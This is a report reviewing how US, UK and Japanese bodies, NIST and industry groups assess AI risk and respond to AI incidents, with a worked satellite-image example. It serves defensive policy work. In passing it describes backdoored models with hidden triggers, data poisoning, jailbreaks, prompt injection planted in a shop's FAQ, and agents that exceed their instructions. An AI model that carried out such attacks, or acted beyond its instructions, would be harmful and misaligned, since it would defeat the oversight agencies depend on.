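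The new policy is supposed to follow the budget office's AI rules for ordinary agencies as far as appropriate. Those rules, from April 2025, also have a high-impact category, minimum practices and waivers, so the new policy could resemble the framework it replaces, though for now this is only a guess. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, a response by the privacy group EPIC, objects that NSPM-11 calls for protecting civil liberties but gives agencies little information on how to do it.

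The White House also gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI and write a joint strategy for managing its risks. White House officials review both before publication.

NSPM-11 defines AI incident response as preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", whether intentional or not. The definition includes malfunctions as well as attacks and is broader than CISA's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, but it fits poorly when an AI agent performs very well while doing something nobody asked for. It has no practical effect within the memorandum because the term appears in none of the memorandum's orders, though it may appear in the classified annex.

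A companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), reorganised the committee that is supposed to write the new AI policy. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Centralizes Cyber Oversight of Nat Sec Systems*, the memorandum also made NIST's security baselines the minimum for all national security systems, unless the committee sets complementary standards. Previously, NIST's standards applied to these systems only if the officials responsible for them approved. The change should help NIST's security requirements for AI reach the most sensitive systems, although a security baseline is not a procedure for handling incidents.

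### The Pentagon's guide

The Department of Defense (DoD), which the administration now calls the Department of War, assesses AI largely through a process it already used for other computer systems. This process, the Risk Management Framework, requires a senior official to authorise every system before it begins operating. The *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) adapts the process to AI. The guide consists of advice and best practices, but authorisation is mandatory.

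| Step | For any system | What the guide adds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Identify the mission, the information involved and the people responsible | Plan the security of the data before buying anything, and find out where training data came from |
| Categorise | Rate the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Consider training data, inputs and outputs, and review the rating as the outputs change |
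| Select | Choose security measures, called controls, from a standard catalogue | Consult separate lists of controls for the model and for the computers that host it |
| Implement | Put the controls in place | Train the model in an authorised environment and keep earlier versions |
| Assess | Check that the controls work | Check the model's code, data and suppliers, and retest it after security fixes |
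| Authorise | A senior official accepts the remaining risk or refuses | Add the evidence about the model to the host system's file |
| Monitor | Watch for new weaknesses and review the controls at least once a year | Watch for departures from trained behaviour, and decide in advance when to retrain |

One reason to review outputs is that AI systems gather so much information. A model may combine many harmless documents into an answer that reveals a secret, in which case the system needs stronger protection than any of the documents did. The guide recommends a review at least whenever the system comes up for reauthorisation.

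The lists of controls serve much the same purpose as NIST's control overlays for AI. DoD built them around a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The second version of the guide, in July 2025, mainly added controls for models. It describes threats such as backdoors, in which an attacker alters the training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular trigger.

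A model goes through a shorter procedure called "Assess Only" rather than a separate authorisation, and the results go into the file of the system that hosts it. Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation unless the authorising official decides that the risk has changed. This is practical when developers release new models every few months. But replacing a model can change what a system does far more than an ordinary software update would, and the system may not be reauthorised if the official doesn't recognise that the risk has changed.

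If a scan finds a serious weakness that the team cannot fix, the official can refuse authorisation or justify going ahead in a written plan that records the remaining risk. Officials can also accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they document their reasons. DoD lets each of its organisations set its own risk tolerance and acknowledges that it has no general answer to how much evidence is enough.

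The guide is weakest on failures without an attacker. It mentions bias and drift, but it leaves performance standards to the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, and authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance". Its tables of threats cover attackers, unauthorised users and configuration errors, but not agents that overstep their instructions. For deployed systems, the tables list an incident response plan for the host computers. For the model, they list response training and exercises but no response plan. A team could follow these lists and have a good plan for a server failure without deciding what to do when the model starts giving bad answers.

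DoD requires an agreement whenever an AI system connects to a system outside its authorised boundary. One reason is to keep defenders from mistaking the AI's activity for an intruder's. With an AI agent, they could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss harmful activity because the connection is authorised.

The process around the guide is changing. In September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is supposed to rely more on automation and continuous monitoring. The department still listed the AI guide in its online library in July 2026, so the advice seems to remain in place, even if the names of the steps change.

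### The defence authorization acts

Congress has asked for more than the guide provides. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) that became law on 18 December 2025, gives the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety restrictions) among the risks the policy must address. The policy must extend existing cybersecurity frameworks, which is the same approach as the guide's, but Congress made it compulsory.

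*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI procurement, and tells officials to weigh the costs of these requirements against their benefits. The focus on procurement matters because a supplier has much more reason to hand over evidence before it wins a contract than afterwards.

The most ambitious provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, requires a standard framework for assessing AI models, which the Pentagon must use on all its major AI systems. Specialists in each area of work help to set the standards. If the Pentagon does this well, a commander could compare two models on the same tests instead of relying on files that different teams wrote for different purposes. However, according to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the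 result may be less focused on safety than the statute suggests because the department emphasizes accelerating AI. Congress and the Pentagon agree more on cybersecurity, according to the same analysis.

A House Armed Services Committee subcommittee draft for fiscal 2027 includes an "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program" for the Pentagon. This would fill a gap, since neither the October 2024 framework nor the guide gives agencies a common channel for reporting AI failures. The draft also has a section on a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

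### The British proposal

In Britain, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) started from the problem of buying AI from outside suppliers. Powell and Oswald (2024) argue in *AI Assurance for UK National Security* that national security bodies need industry's help to keep up with the best AI because they lack the skills and money to build it all themselves. However, an agency cannot directly oversee a supplier's design and development work.

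Their proposal centres on an AI system card, a structured document that describes the system to the agency buying it. According to the UK government's summary, *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, the proposal includes guidance on how suppliers might prove that a system is ethical, lawful, secure and reliable.

The White House faced a similar problem in 2024 but made the agency responsible for dealing with it. If an agency could not see the data behind a model, it had to obtain "sufficient descriptive information" from the supplier and document the data's origins and quality as far as practicable. With a card, suppliers would know in advance what the agency expected, and the agency could compare their answers.

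Like any questionnaire, the card relies on full answers, in this case from suppliers. According to the government's summary, suppliers may be reluctant to share all the relevant information, and agencies need considerable expertise to use the approach. A company could describe its testing in detail but leave out a test that its model failed. There may also be too few outside experts to check the answers. techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, which presents a later paper by CETaS and Imperial College London, notes that several factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and demand for them.

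### An example: sorting satellite images

Suppose an intelligence agency within the Pentagon wants to look for mobile missile launchers using a model that ranks satellite images so that analysts see the most important ones first. Each day, 10,000 images arrive, 20 of them show launchers, and the analysts have time to examine 500.

The first step under the October 2024 framework would have been to categorise the use. Ranking images is not prohibited, but it would come close to a prohibited use if officers also relied on the ranking to check for civilians before a strike, because that use needed rigorous testing and trained oversight. Ranking is also not on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. People still write the intelligence reports, so AI is not the only means of producing them.

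The remaining test is the general one, which asks whether the ranking is a principal basis for a risky decision. Analysts never see 9,500 of the images, solely because of the model, so the use should count as high-impact if a launcher in one of those images could affect a decision about war. An official in a hurry could still argue that the ranking isn't a principal basis, since analysts judge every image they see for themselves. The agency would have chosen the category itself, and could have avoided all of the minimum practices by choosing the lower one.

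The agency then has to test the model against the alternatives. The simplest alternative is to pick 500 images at random, which would find one launcher a day on average. A model that places 18 of the 20 launchers in its top 500 would find 18 times as many. The tests should also include snow, camouflage, unfamiliar sensors and vehicles that were not in the training data. A reviewer from outside the development team should check the results.

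The Pentagon's security process runs alongside this. Confidentiality probably deserves a high rating, because a thief who copied the rankings would learn what the United States is looking for. Integrity does too, because someone who tampered with the model could hide launchers. Availability might be less critical if analysts can go back to sorting images by hand. The team would then check where the model and its training data came from, look for signs of tampering and test whether an adversary could fool the model. The model might not need a new authorisation if its host platform already has one.

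Two people may each accept part of the remaining risk. The authorising official accepts the security risk, but isn't responsible for how well the model finds launchers. The framework required the agency to establish who was accountable for that performance, and required senior leaders to approve uses that posed significant risks. Now that the framework is gone, the rules for accepting the performance risk depend on the agency's own policies and whatever the successor policy contains.

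Now suppose the adversary repaints its launchers, and the model places only 8 of the 20 in its top 500. Analysts still see launchers every day, so the model still seems to work. They might conclude that the adversary has moved 10 launchers elsewhere. Analysts could catch the failure by checking a random sample of 200 low-ranked images each day.

| | During testing | After repainting |
|---|---|---|
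| Launchers in the top 500 images | 18 | 8 |
| Launchers in the other 9,500 | 2 | 12 |
| Chance that a daily sample of 200 finds at least one | 4% | 23% |

Over ten days, the sample would turn up about 2.5 launchers after the repainting, compared with 0.4 before. That would probably be enough to raise suspicion, but the sampling takes more than a week and adds 40% to the analysts' workload. Both the framework and the guide call for monitoring, but neither specifies how much. The agency should settle this before deployment, when it can still decide that a model needing so much checking is worth less than it seemed.

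The repainting also shows how poorly the documents fit together. The Pentagon's guide lists evasion of a model as a threat, so the team should have considered this risk in advance. An actual evasion is probably not an incident under federal law, but responding to it does fall within NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response, because the model's performance has degraded.

### Self-assessment, waivers and closed models

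The most common argument for light assessment is that agencies need to adopt AI quickly, and officials from both parties have made it. When the Biden administration released its memorandum, NSM-25, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, warned that the United States risked "squandering our hard-earned lead" unless it deployed AI faster, FedScoop reported. The Trump administration then complained that Biden's rules had slowed adoption. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House says NSM-25 burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

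In the satellite example, analysts miss about 17 launchers each day that they could have seen with the model. This is a good reason to start with a limited trial, which the framework encouraged, while analysts continue to check some of the images the model ranks low. It is a much weaker reason to skip the tests, because the agency would not know the figure of 17 without those tests.

Self-assessment is harder to defend. Under the framework, the chief AI officer was supposed to promote AI within the agency and remove barriers to its use. The same officer oversaw compliance, usually chaired the governance board and granted the waivers. The officer could also serve as the independent evaluator of any system he or she had not been directly involved in developing. Privacy and civil liberties officers provided some check, but they worked for the same agency.

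People outside the agency that wants a classified system can review it, because many of them have clearances. The NSA or another intelligence agency could test the satellite model without revealing anything to the public. Secrecy is the usual objection to outside review, but it only requires choosing the reviewer carefully. The standard test methods that NSPM-11 calls for would make outside review easier, if agencies have to use them and someone else sees the results.

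In a crisis, an agency may need a tool before it can finish the paperwork, and a written waiver is better than quietly ignoring the rule. The framework's reporting requirements were fairly strict, but an officer could renew a waiver indefinitely, and one ground for granting it, "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", could describe almost any inconvenient test. NSPM-11 has no waivers for safety practices because it sets no such practices itself. It does let agencies make exceptions to its requirement that they end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

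Suppliers' models will probably remain hard to inspect, whatever rules are in force. An agency can learn a lot by testing a model from the outside, including how often it misses launchers, but it is unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor that way. If someone had trained the satellite model to ignore vehicles with a certain pattern on the roof, it could pass every test that did not include the pattern. A supplier's list of software components would not reveal the problem either. The agency would need the training data, the weights or a trustworthy account of how the supplier protected them.

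Governments have some leverage as customers. An essay in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that what governments and companies require and buy over the next three years will determine which suppliers operate at scale, and on whose terms. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the supplier provides evidence about its training, but that threat is less convincing when only a few companies make the best models and the president has ordered agencies to adopt those models without delay.

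In NSPM-11, the White House focuses more on controlling suppliers than on gaining insight into their models. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help risk assessment by preventing suppliers from replacing a tested model with an untested one without approval. But it could also slow containment. If a developer discovers a backdoor in a model that the military is using, it would have to persuade an official to switch the model off, and it may be the only party that understands the danger.

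## NIST's cybersecurity profile and control overlays for AI

NIST is adapting its two most widely used security documents to AI. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve, and NIST is writing a profile that explains how they apply to AI. Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of controls, such as limiting each user's access or keeping an audit log, and NIST is writing a series of control overlays that select and adapt these for particular uses of AI. The profile and the overlays are both unfinished. The latest public text of the profile dates from December 2025, and that of the overlays from January 2026.

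### The Cyber AI Profile

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three focus areas:

- Secure means protecting an organisation's own AI systems, along with their data, their suppliers and the other systems they rely on.
- Defend means using AI for cyber defence, for example to sort through alerts, and managing the risks of doing so.
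- Thwart means resisting attackers who use AI, whether to fake a manager's voice or to automate the stages of an intrusion.

The Thwart column is relevant even to organisations with no AI of their own. The profile therefore covers victims of AI-assisted attacks, whether or not those attacks count as "AI incidents".

The framework contains 106 detailed outcomes, called subcategories. For each one, the draft gives general advice where AI makes a difference, then a proposed priority and further advice for each focus area. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues insist does not mean low. They call the choice of priorities subjective. These are their proposals for five of the outcomes on risk assessment:

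| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify threats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Record the likelihood and impact of threats | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use those ratings to understand risk and rank responses | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Choose, plan and track responses | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Manage changes and assess their risk | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Recording likelihood has the top priority in every column, but the draft gives no method for estimating it. The advice mostly lists possible problems, such as poisoned training data, leaks and feedback loops that amplify errors. Using the ratings to judge the risk to an organisation's own AI has a priority of only 3, and the only advice is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". It is odd to treat this step as more routine than the rating itself, since the standard practice relies on experience that few organisations have with AI.

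Megas and colleagues suggest that AI could support incident response by locking down systems automatically, drafting incident reports and helping to decide which systems to restore first. This could save time against attackers who move within hours. But a defensive AI that can disconnect machines could also cause an outage, either by mistake or because an attacker misled it. The draft advises organisations to decide in advance when to switch off the AI's autonomy during a response. It also recommends human checks and confidence thresholds, so that staff know when an output is reliable enough to act on. Each organisation would have to choose its own thresholds.

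The profile covers only cybersecurity. Megas and colleagues warn that AI systems can behave unexpectedly and that some can run code on their own, but their example of autonomous behaviour is an agent that someone manipulates into running code. A model used for intelligence work that gives bad advice even though no one has attacked it is mostly outside the profile's scope.

### Changes after the January workshop

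NIST discussed the draft at a workshop on 14 January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants wanted consistent terms, worked use cases and a profile that would stay useful as AI changes. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a follow-up session in April, proposes two substantial changes.

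NIST would prefer to remove the priorities. Commenters found the levels unclear and asked how NIST had chosen them. NIST also reasoned that a hospital and a retailer have different needs, that an organisation using two profiles might get conflicting rankings, and that rankings would quickly become outdated. A low ranking could also make it harder for a security team to get funding for something its organisation considers critical.

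These are good reasons to distrust a single ranking, but without one, a small agency would face 106 outcomes in three focus areas with little indication of where to start. Another option in the essay was to rate how much AI changes ordinary practice for each outcome as minimal, significant or substantial. This would probably be more useful than no rating, because a busy team could go straight to the substantial changes and NIST would not have to decide which outcomes matter most to a hospital.

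The other proposal concerns the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST gives encryption as an example of where the phrase fits, because encrypting a model's weights is no different from encrypting other stored data. Commenters objected that the phrase was ambiguous and could hide differences such as attacks through prompts. NIST favours replacing it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified."

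The new wording is more candid, but under NIST's preferred definition it still means that an organisation's existing security activities are sufficient for AI. That doesn't follow, because NIST may have missed a problem. An alternative definition in the essay would have included a reminder to apply safeguards to AI components and to the channels through which an AI acts, which is safer advice when the technology is this new.

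The wording could also matter in court. The profile is voluntary, but *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could come to treat the profile as a benchmark. A company sued over a breach might then point to a row in which NIST had called its existing programme sufficient.

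NIST planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, and in May it held further sessions on AI agents and more usable formats. But in mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no draft after December 2025, so the April proposals are not yet final.

### The control overlays

The overlays are meant to be more practical than the profile. In January, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline that explains how it will write them. NIST starts with attacks from its taxonomy and finds the controls that would counter each one. It then works out which of those controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the selection to a particular use of AI.

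| Planned volume | Subject | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Method and background | Part of the January outline |
| A | Predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies | Outline with 11 sample controls |
| B | Generative AI, such as chatbots | Proposed use case |
| C | Controls for AI developers | Proposed use case |
| D | AI agents, alone or in groups | Proposed use cases |

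NIST first aimed to issue a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target for the first two volumes to between April and June 2026 and planned to complete the series in 2027 if resources allow. In early December, the project's page, renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the outline.

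The volume on agents comes last in the planned order, although agents fit existing procedures worst. The delay may give NIST better material for the agent overlay. The outline relies on the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, and the draft that NIST released in November adds an index of attacks on agents. The developer volume may also cover more than attacks on AI, because NIST plans to connect its controls to draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models.

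The sample controls show that the adaptation can be modest. For ten of the eleven, NIST only adds explanation. For vulnerability scanning, it also recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals that depend on the risk. In its explanation of access rights, NIST suggests giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own identity instead of a shared account, which would help a response team cut off one of them without stopping the rest.

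The outline names 48 further controls that might go into the predictive overlay. None of these, and none of the eleven samples, comes from the catalogue's incident response family. NIST assumes that organisations already have the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm, so they should have an ordinary response plan. However, the outline adapts other controls from that baseline where AI makes a difference, and AI changes incident response considerably. The list is incomplete, so NIST could still add incident response controls.

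The moderate baseline is also a poor fit for much national security work. For example, the intelligence agency with the satellite-image model would probably rate confidentiality and integrity as high. NSPM-12 made NIST's baselines the minimum for national security systems. But six of the eleven sample controls are additions to the moderate baseline, so officials might have to adopt those six separately.

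### From an outcome to a test

To see how the documents fit together, suppose the agency discovers that the satellite model misses repainted missile launchers and wants to replace it with a retrained version.

1. The Cybersecurity Framework contains an outcome, numbered ID.RA-07, that organisations manage changes, assess their risk, and record and track them. It applies to any computer system.
2. In the profile, Megas and colleagues add that even small changes to an AI system can create risks nobody could have known about beforehand. It may be impossible to predict the effect of a change without making it and testing the result. They recommend recording every change to the software, settings and training data, and they refer readers to a control called CM-04, "Impact Analyses".
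3. In the overlay outline, NIST explains CM-04 for predictive AI. The analysis should cover the model's behaviour and the data pipeline as well as the computers and software. The outline also proposes an extension of this control, CM-04(01), under which the organisation tests changes in a separate environment. NIST has not yet written any guidance on how to apply it to AI.
4. The agency turns this into a measure. It runs both versions of the model on the same test images, on computers that analysts don't use for live work, and compares the results before it replaces anything.

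Suppose the test images show 100 launchers in the old paint and 100 in the new. The current model finds 90 of the old and 40 of the new, while the retrained one finds 75 and 85. The retrained model finds more launchers in total, 160 instead of 130, but it misses 25 in the old paint instead of 10, and the adversary may not have repainted its whole force. If the agency had decided beforehand to reject any version that got more than five percentage points worse on either group, the retrained model would fail, and the agency could keep working on it or run both models together.

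The last step provides most of the value, but the agency gets the least help with it. Someone still has to choose the images, divide them into groups and set the limit. The earlier layers are useful mainly because they make the test harder to forget, and because the results give the authorising official evidence on whether the risk has changed.

### Why assessors disagree

A test like this can measure how often a model misses a launcher. It is much harder to estimate how likely an adversary is to poison the training data or steal the model. Attackers choose their targets and adapt to defences, so the frequency of past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones, even where there are recorded cases.

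Two competent assessors can therefore read the same file and reach different ratings. One may rate data poisoning as moderately likely based on the supplier's account of its security, while the other, who trusts the supplier less, rates it as highly likely. If both consider the impact high, NIST's lookup table gives a moderate risk for the first and a high risk for the second. An official who accepts moderate risks but refuses high ones would approve the system on the first assessment and reject it on the second. The choice of assessor could also affect which supplier wins a contract.

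### Rules based on MITRE ATLAS

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) proposes replacing much of this judgement with fixed rules. It builds on MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI that also underlies the Pentagon's lists of controls. ATLAS describes attackers' aims, the techniques they use to achieve them and the mitigations that counter each technique. It has no scoring system, so the paper adds one.

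An assessor begins by scoring controls from 0 to 3, using specified files as evidence. For limits on how often someone can query a model, 0 means no limit, 1 a fixed limit, 2 a separate limit for each customer and 3 a limit that adapts to use. The rules then combine these scores into a strength for each mitigation in ATLAS. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation, while others can substitute for one another:

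Strength of a mitigation = the lower of (the weakest mandatory control, the strongest substitute)

If a mitigation has mandatory controls at 3 and 2 and substitutes at 0 and 1, for example, its strength is 1. Finally, the rules rate how feasible each attack technique is. They distinguish core mitigations, which block the attack directly, from optional ones, which provide extra protection. The program checks these conditions from the top and stops at the first that holds:

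- Feasibility is 3, the highest, if any core mitigation has a strength of 0.
- It is 2 if any core mitigation is at 1, or any optional one is at 0.
- It is 1 if any core mitigation is at 2, or any optional one is at 1.
- Otherwise it is 0.

Huang and colleagues used an automated solver to check the rules across every possible combination of scores. It confirmed that the rules always produce a valid answer, apply the conditions in the right order and never rate an attack as more feasible because a control has improved. This is an advantage over an informal scoring sheet, which could contain a contradiction that nobody notices. But the solver checked only the logic of the rules and could not check whether people had assigned the right mitigations to each attack.

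They then tried the method on five open-source AI projects, including KServe and vLLM, two programs for running models on servers. The full method has 62 controls, but only 15 were visible in public code repositories. With those 15, they could use the rules to rate 54 attack techniques.

One experiment recalculated the results as if each project had raised a set of up to eight controls to the maximum. A summary score of feasibility and impact fell by 7% to 18%. However, every project still had attacks at the highest level of feasibility, because the improvements left some core mitigations unchanged. KServe's count of such attacks stayed at 19.

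In another, Huang and colleagues made real changes to copies of KServe and vLLM, adding an automatic inventory of software components and an automatic scan for flaws. In each project, one technique out of 54 dropped by one level. The small effect is plausible, since neither change addresses problems such as weak access control. The method can evidently detect real engineering work, but the researchers did not try to attack the projects, so the test does not show whether the attack became any harder in practice.

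### Agreement between two assessors

The same evidence and scores always produce the same result, but people assign the scores. A second assessor independently rescored KServe and vLLM, and the two assessors gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases (60%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.41. All but one of the disagreements were by a single level, so Huang and colleagues argue that they are unlikely to change the final ratings much.

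Their own rules give some reason to doubt this. A core mitigation with a strength of 0 sends an attack straight to the top level, and in seven of the twelve disagreements one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not. Consider an attacker who tries to copy a model by sending it many queries. Huang and colleagues suggest access control and query limits as core mitigations for such attacks, with monitoring as optional. If each mitigation depends on a single control, the assessors' actual scores for KServe lead to different results:

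| | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (core) | 2 | 1 |
| Query limits (core) | 1 | 0 |
| Abuse detection (optional) | 0 | 1 |
| Feasibility of the attack | 2 | 3 |

The real rules combine more controls, so the effect could be smaller in practice. Huang and colleagues could have measured it by running the rules on both sets of scores, but they report agreement only on the scores. When assessors disagree, Huang and colleagues recommend that both look at the evidence again and keep the lower score if it is still ambiguous. This produces a single answer, but another pair of assessors might reach a different one. An agency could instead calculate the result from both sets of scores and show the official any attack whose rating differs between them.

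Many of the disagreements arose when a project's documents described a practice but no file proved that the project enforced it. An auditor can resolve that kind of disagreement by asking for better evidence, which would help much less if two people simply interpreted the word "likely" differently.

The scores also depend on human judgement in setting the rules. When Huang and colleagues made every control mandatory, all five projects received the worst possible score, both before and after the hypothetical improvements. A more permissive version made the improvements look larger than the original rules did. Agencies that want comparable results would therefore have to agree on one version of the rules, and someone would have to update it as MITRE revises the catalogue.

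### Risks outside the rules

The method assesses feasibility, meaning how achievable an attack is once the attacker has the necessary access. Huang and colleagues explicitly leave out how often anyone will try, so the method doesn't establish how likely an attack is. An attack on an obscure leaf-disease classifier, one of their five projects, could be easy but of no interest to a foreign state, while a determined state might spend years attacking the satellite model even if that is difficult. An agency still needs intelligence about its adversaries to judge which attacks are likely.

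They also gave every attack the same impact, 2 out of 3, because they could not tell from public code how anyone used the software. In a real assessment, the system's owner would supply the impact. If people disagreed about it, Huang and colleagues suggest recording a range and using the top of it in reports to senior officials. This is sensible, but half of the risk calculation still depends on the judgement that the rules were meant to limit.

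The scores depend on what an assessor can see. A project with a well-rehearsed but private response plan gets a 0 for it, the same as a project with no plan. An assessor inside an agency could inspect far more than 15 controls, so this weakness should matter less there. It would remain serious for closed models from outside suppliers.

The largest omission is failures that no attacker causes. ATLAS catalogues adversaries' actions, and the method covers attackers in the supply chain, attackers who query the model, and insiders with access to data. The satellite agency can use the rules to record that it monitors its model's performance, but not that the model now finds 8 launchers instead of 18. An AI agent with broad permissions has much the same access as an insider, so some of the same controls would limit the damage it could do. But the rules include no measure of how readily the agent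 exceeds its instructions, which an agency could learn only by testing the agent.

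## Response playbooks for AI systems under attack or in failure

NIST's response guide leaves the specific steps to playbooks, and in 2025 the White House asked agencies to revise theirs for AI. Responders can already use three AI-specific guides, one each from an industry coalition, Japan's AI Safety Institute and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon listed the Japanese and In-Q-Tel guides as existing resources, along with research from Carnegie Mellon University on how organisations document AI incidents.

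### The Coalition for Secure AI framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project of the standards body OASIS Open. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts each phase of NIST's cycle to chatbots, search-based assistants and agents. CoSAI cites revision 3 of the NIST guide but arranges the work under the four phases of revision 2, perhaps because responders need an order to follow. It sorts incidents into five categories:

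| Category | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Poisoned training data, leaks, tampered inputs | Someone adds fake reviews so that a model favours certain products |
| Model | Theft, backdoors, extraction of private data | A secret phrase makes a model label harmful content as safe |
| Deployment | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, unexpected actions by agents | An agent closes a curtain when the user says "thanks" |
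| Infrastructure | Break-ins, overloading, flawed software libraries | An attacker floods a translation service with requests |
| User interaction | Malware, phishing, exploitation of false answers | Criminals use a model to write convincing emails |

CoSAI tells responders to classify a new incident by the five categories, which don't include drift, though a different list in the framework's summary does. A team that followed these instructions could decide that a steadily worsening model was not a security incident and close the case.

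The advice on each phase is more useful:

- **Preparation.** The organisation lists its models and their owners, keeps clean backups and holds exercises every quarter. It logs prompts, answers, model versions, the documents a model retrieves and the tools it uses.
- **Detection and analysis.** Automated filters look for suspicious prompts and unusual usage, and people review what the filters flag.
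- **Containment, eradication and recovery.** Responders copy the evidence, then choose a step that suits the system's design, such as resetting a chatbot's memory, quarantining a data source or disabling an agent's tools. They remove the cause, try to repeat the attack and restore the service in stages.
- **Post-incident activity.** The team reviews the incident within one to two weeks and updates its playbooks.

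Logs help only if someone looks at them. CoSAI's case studies include the 2019 theft of data on more than 106 million people from Capital One. The bank had formally adopted NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and had logs of the intrusion, but it learned of the intrusion from an outsider.

In CoSAI's sample chart of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer does the work. They consult the legal team and inform the communications team. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and the computers that run it, and customers responsible for detecting incidents in their own applications.

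The framework includes six sample playbooks in a format that software can carry out automatically. All six deal with attackers, although CoSAI tells organisations to have playbooks for bias and drift too. One covers attacks on the labels of items in a searchable store:

1. Software checks new labels for signs of manipulation.
2. If a label looks suspicious, the software removes the item from the search index.
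3. It alerts the team that maintains the labels.
4. People review the labels and correct or approve them.
5. The software rebuilds the index.
6. It records the incident.

This playbook has no step for copying evidence, although CoSAI's general advice is to copy evidence before containment. It also has no test after the rebuild and no check on who relied on the bad results. An organisation that automated the playbook as written would skip all three steps.

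### Japan's observability and controllability

The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that incidents are inevitable. AI-IRS stands for "AI Incident Response System", a concept rather than a product. The institute wants to add it to existing procedures and identifies two gaps in the NIST guide.

The first gap is in detection. Designers of conventional systems could decide in advance what to log because the components rarely changed. An AI system may use different data and outside services for each request, so ordinary logs can miss the reason for a bad answer. The second gap is in containment. Responders are used to isolating a server, a network or an account, but an AI failure may involve a model, a document and an outside service at once. If they cannot tell which part to isolate, they may shut down the whole system.

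The AI Safety Institute derives two criteria from these gaps. Observability is how well responders can follow, in real time, the basis for a system's decisions, its internal state and its data flows. Controllability is how well they can limit the damage, ideally by stopping only the affected part.

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| **Observable** | Ideal: responders find the fault and isolate it | Limited control: they see the fault but cannot intervene |
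| **Unobservable** | Limited observation: they can intervene, but stop too much because they don't know the cause | Unmanaged: they can neither explain nor stop it |

Teams can use the criteria to find out before deployment whether a system needs better logs or better switches. However, the AI Safety Institute sets no threshold for either, so two teams could classify the same system differently. The model is also harder to observe than the data around it. The guide recommends tracking a model's internal reasoning, but the explanation a model writes may not reflect what produced its answer. A record of the documents it retrieved is more dependable.

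In one of the guide's three invented scenarios, an attacker hides an instruction in a shop's list of frequently asked questions, and the shop's AI customer service assistant starts telling customers that all returns are free. In the bad version, the warehouse is overwhelmed, the model's developer and the company that adapted it both report nothing wrong, and the shop suspends its use of AI. In the good version, monitoring software detects the edit and switches to a backup list, and the assistant keeps working.

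The AI Safety Institute eventually wants an "AI as an Incident Judge" to infer the cause of an incident, choose the smallest effective containment step and learn from the result. Other software would carry out the decision. This could be much faster than calling a meeting, but an attacker could mislead the judge, as with the defensive AI in NIST's profile. CoSAI warns that AI tools for analysing incidents can become targets, and recommends precautions such as running them in isolation.

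The Japanese guide reports no trial of such a judge. Until someone tests one, it would be safer to limit it to steps that people can easily reverse, such as hiding a document from search results.

### In-Q-Tel's short-term containment plan

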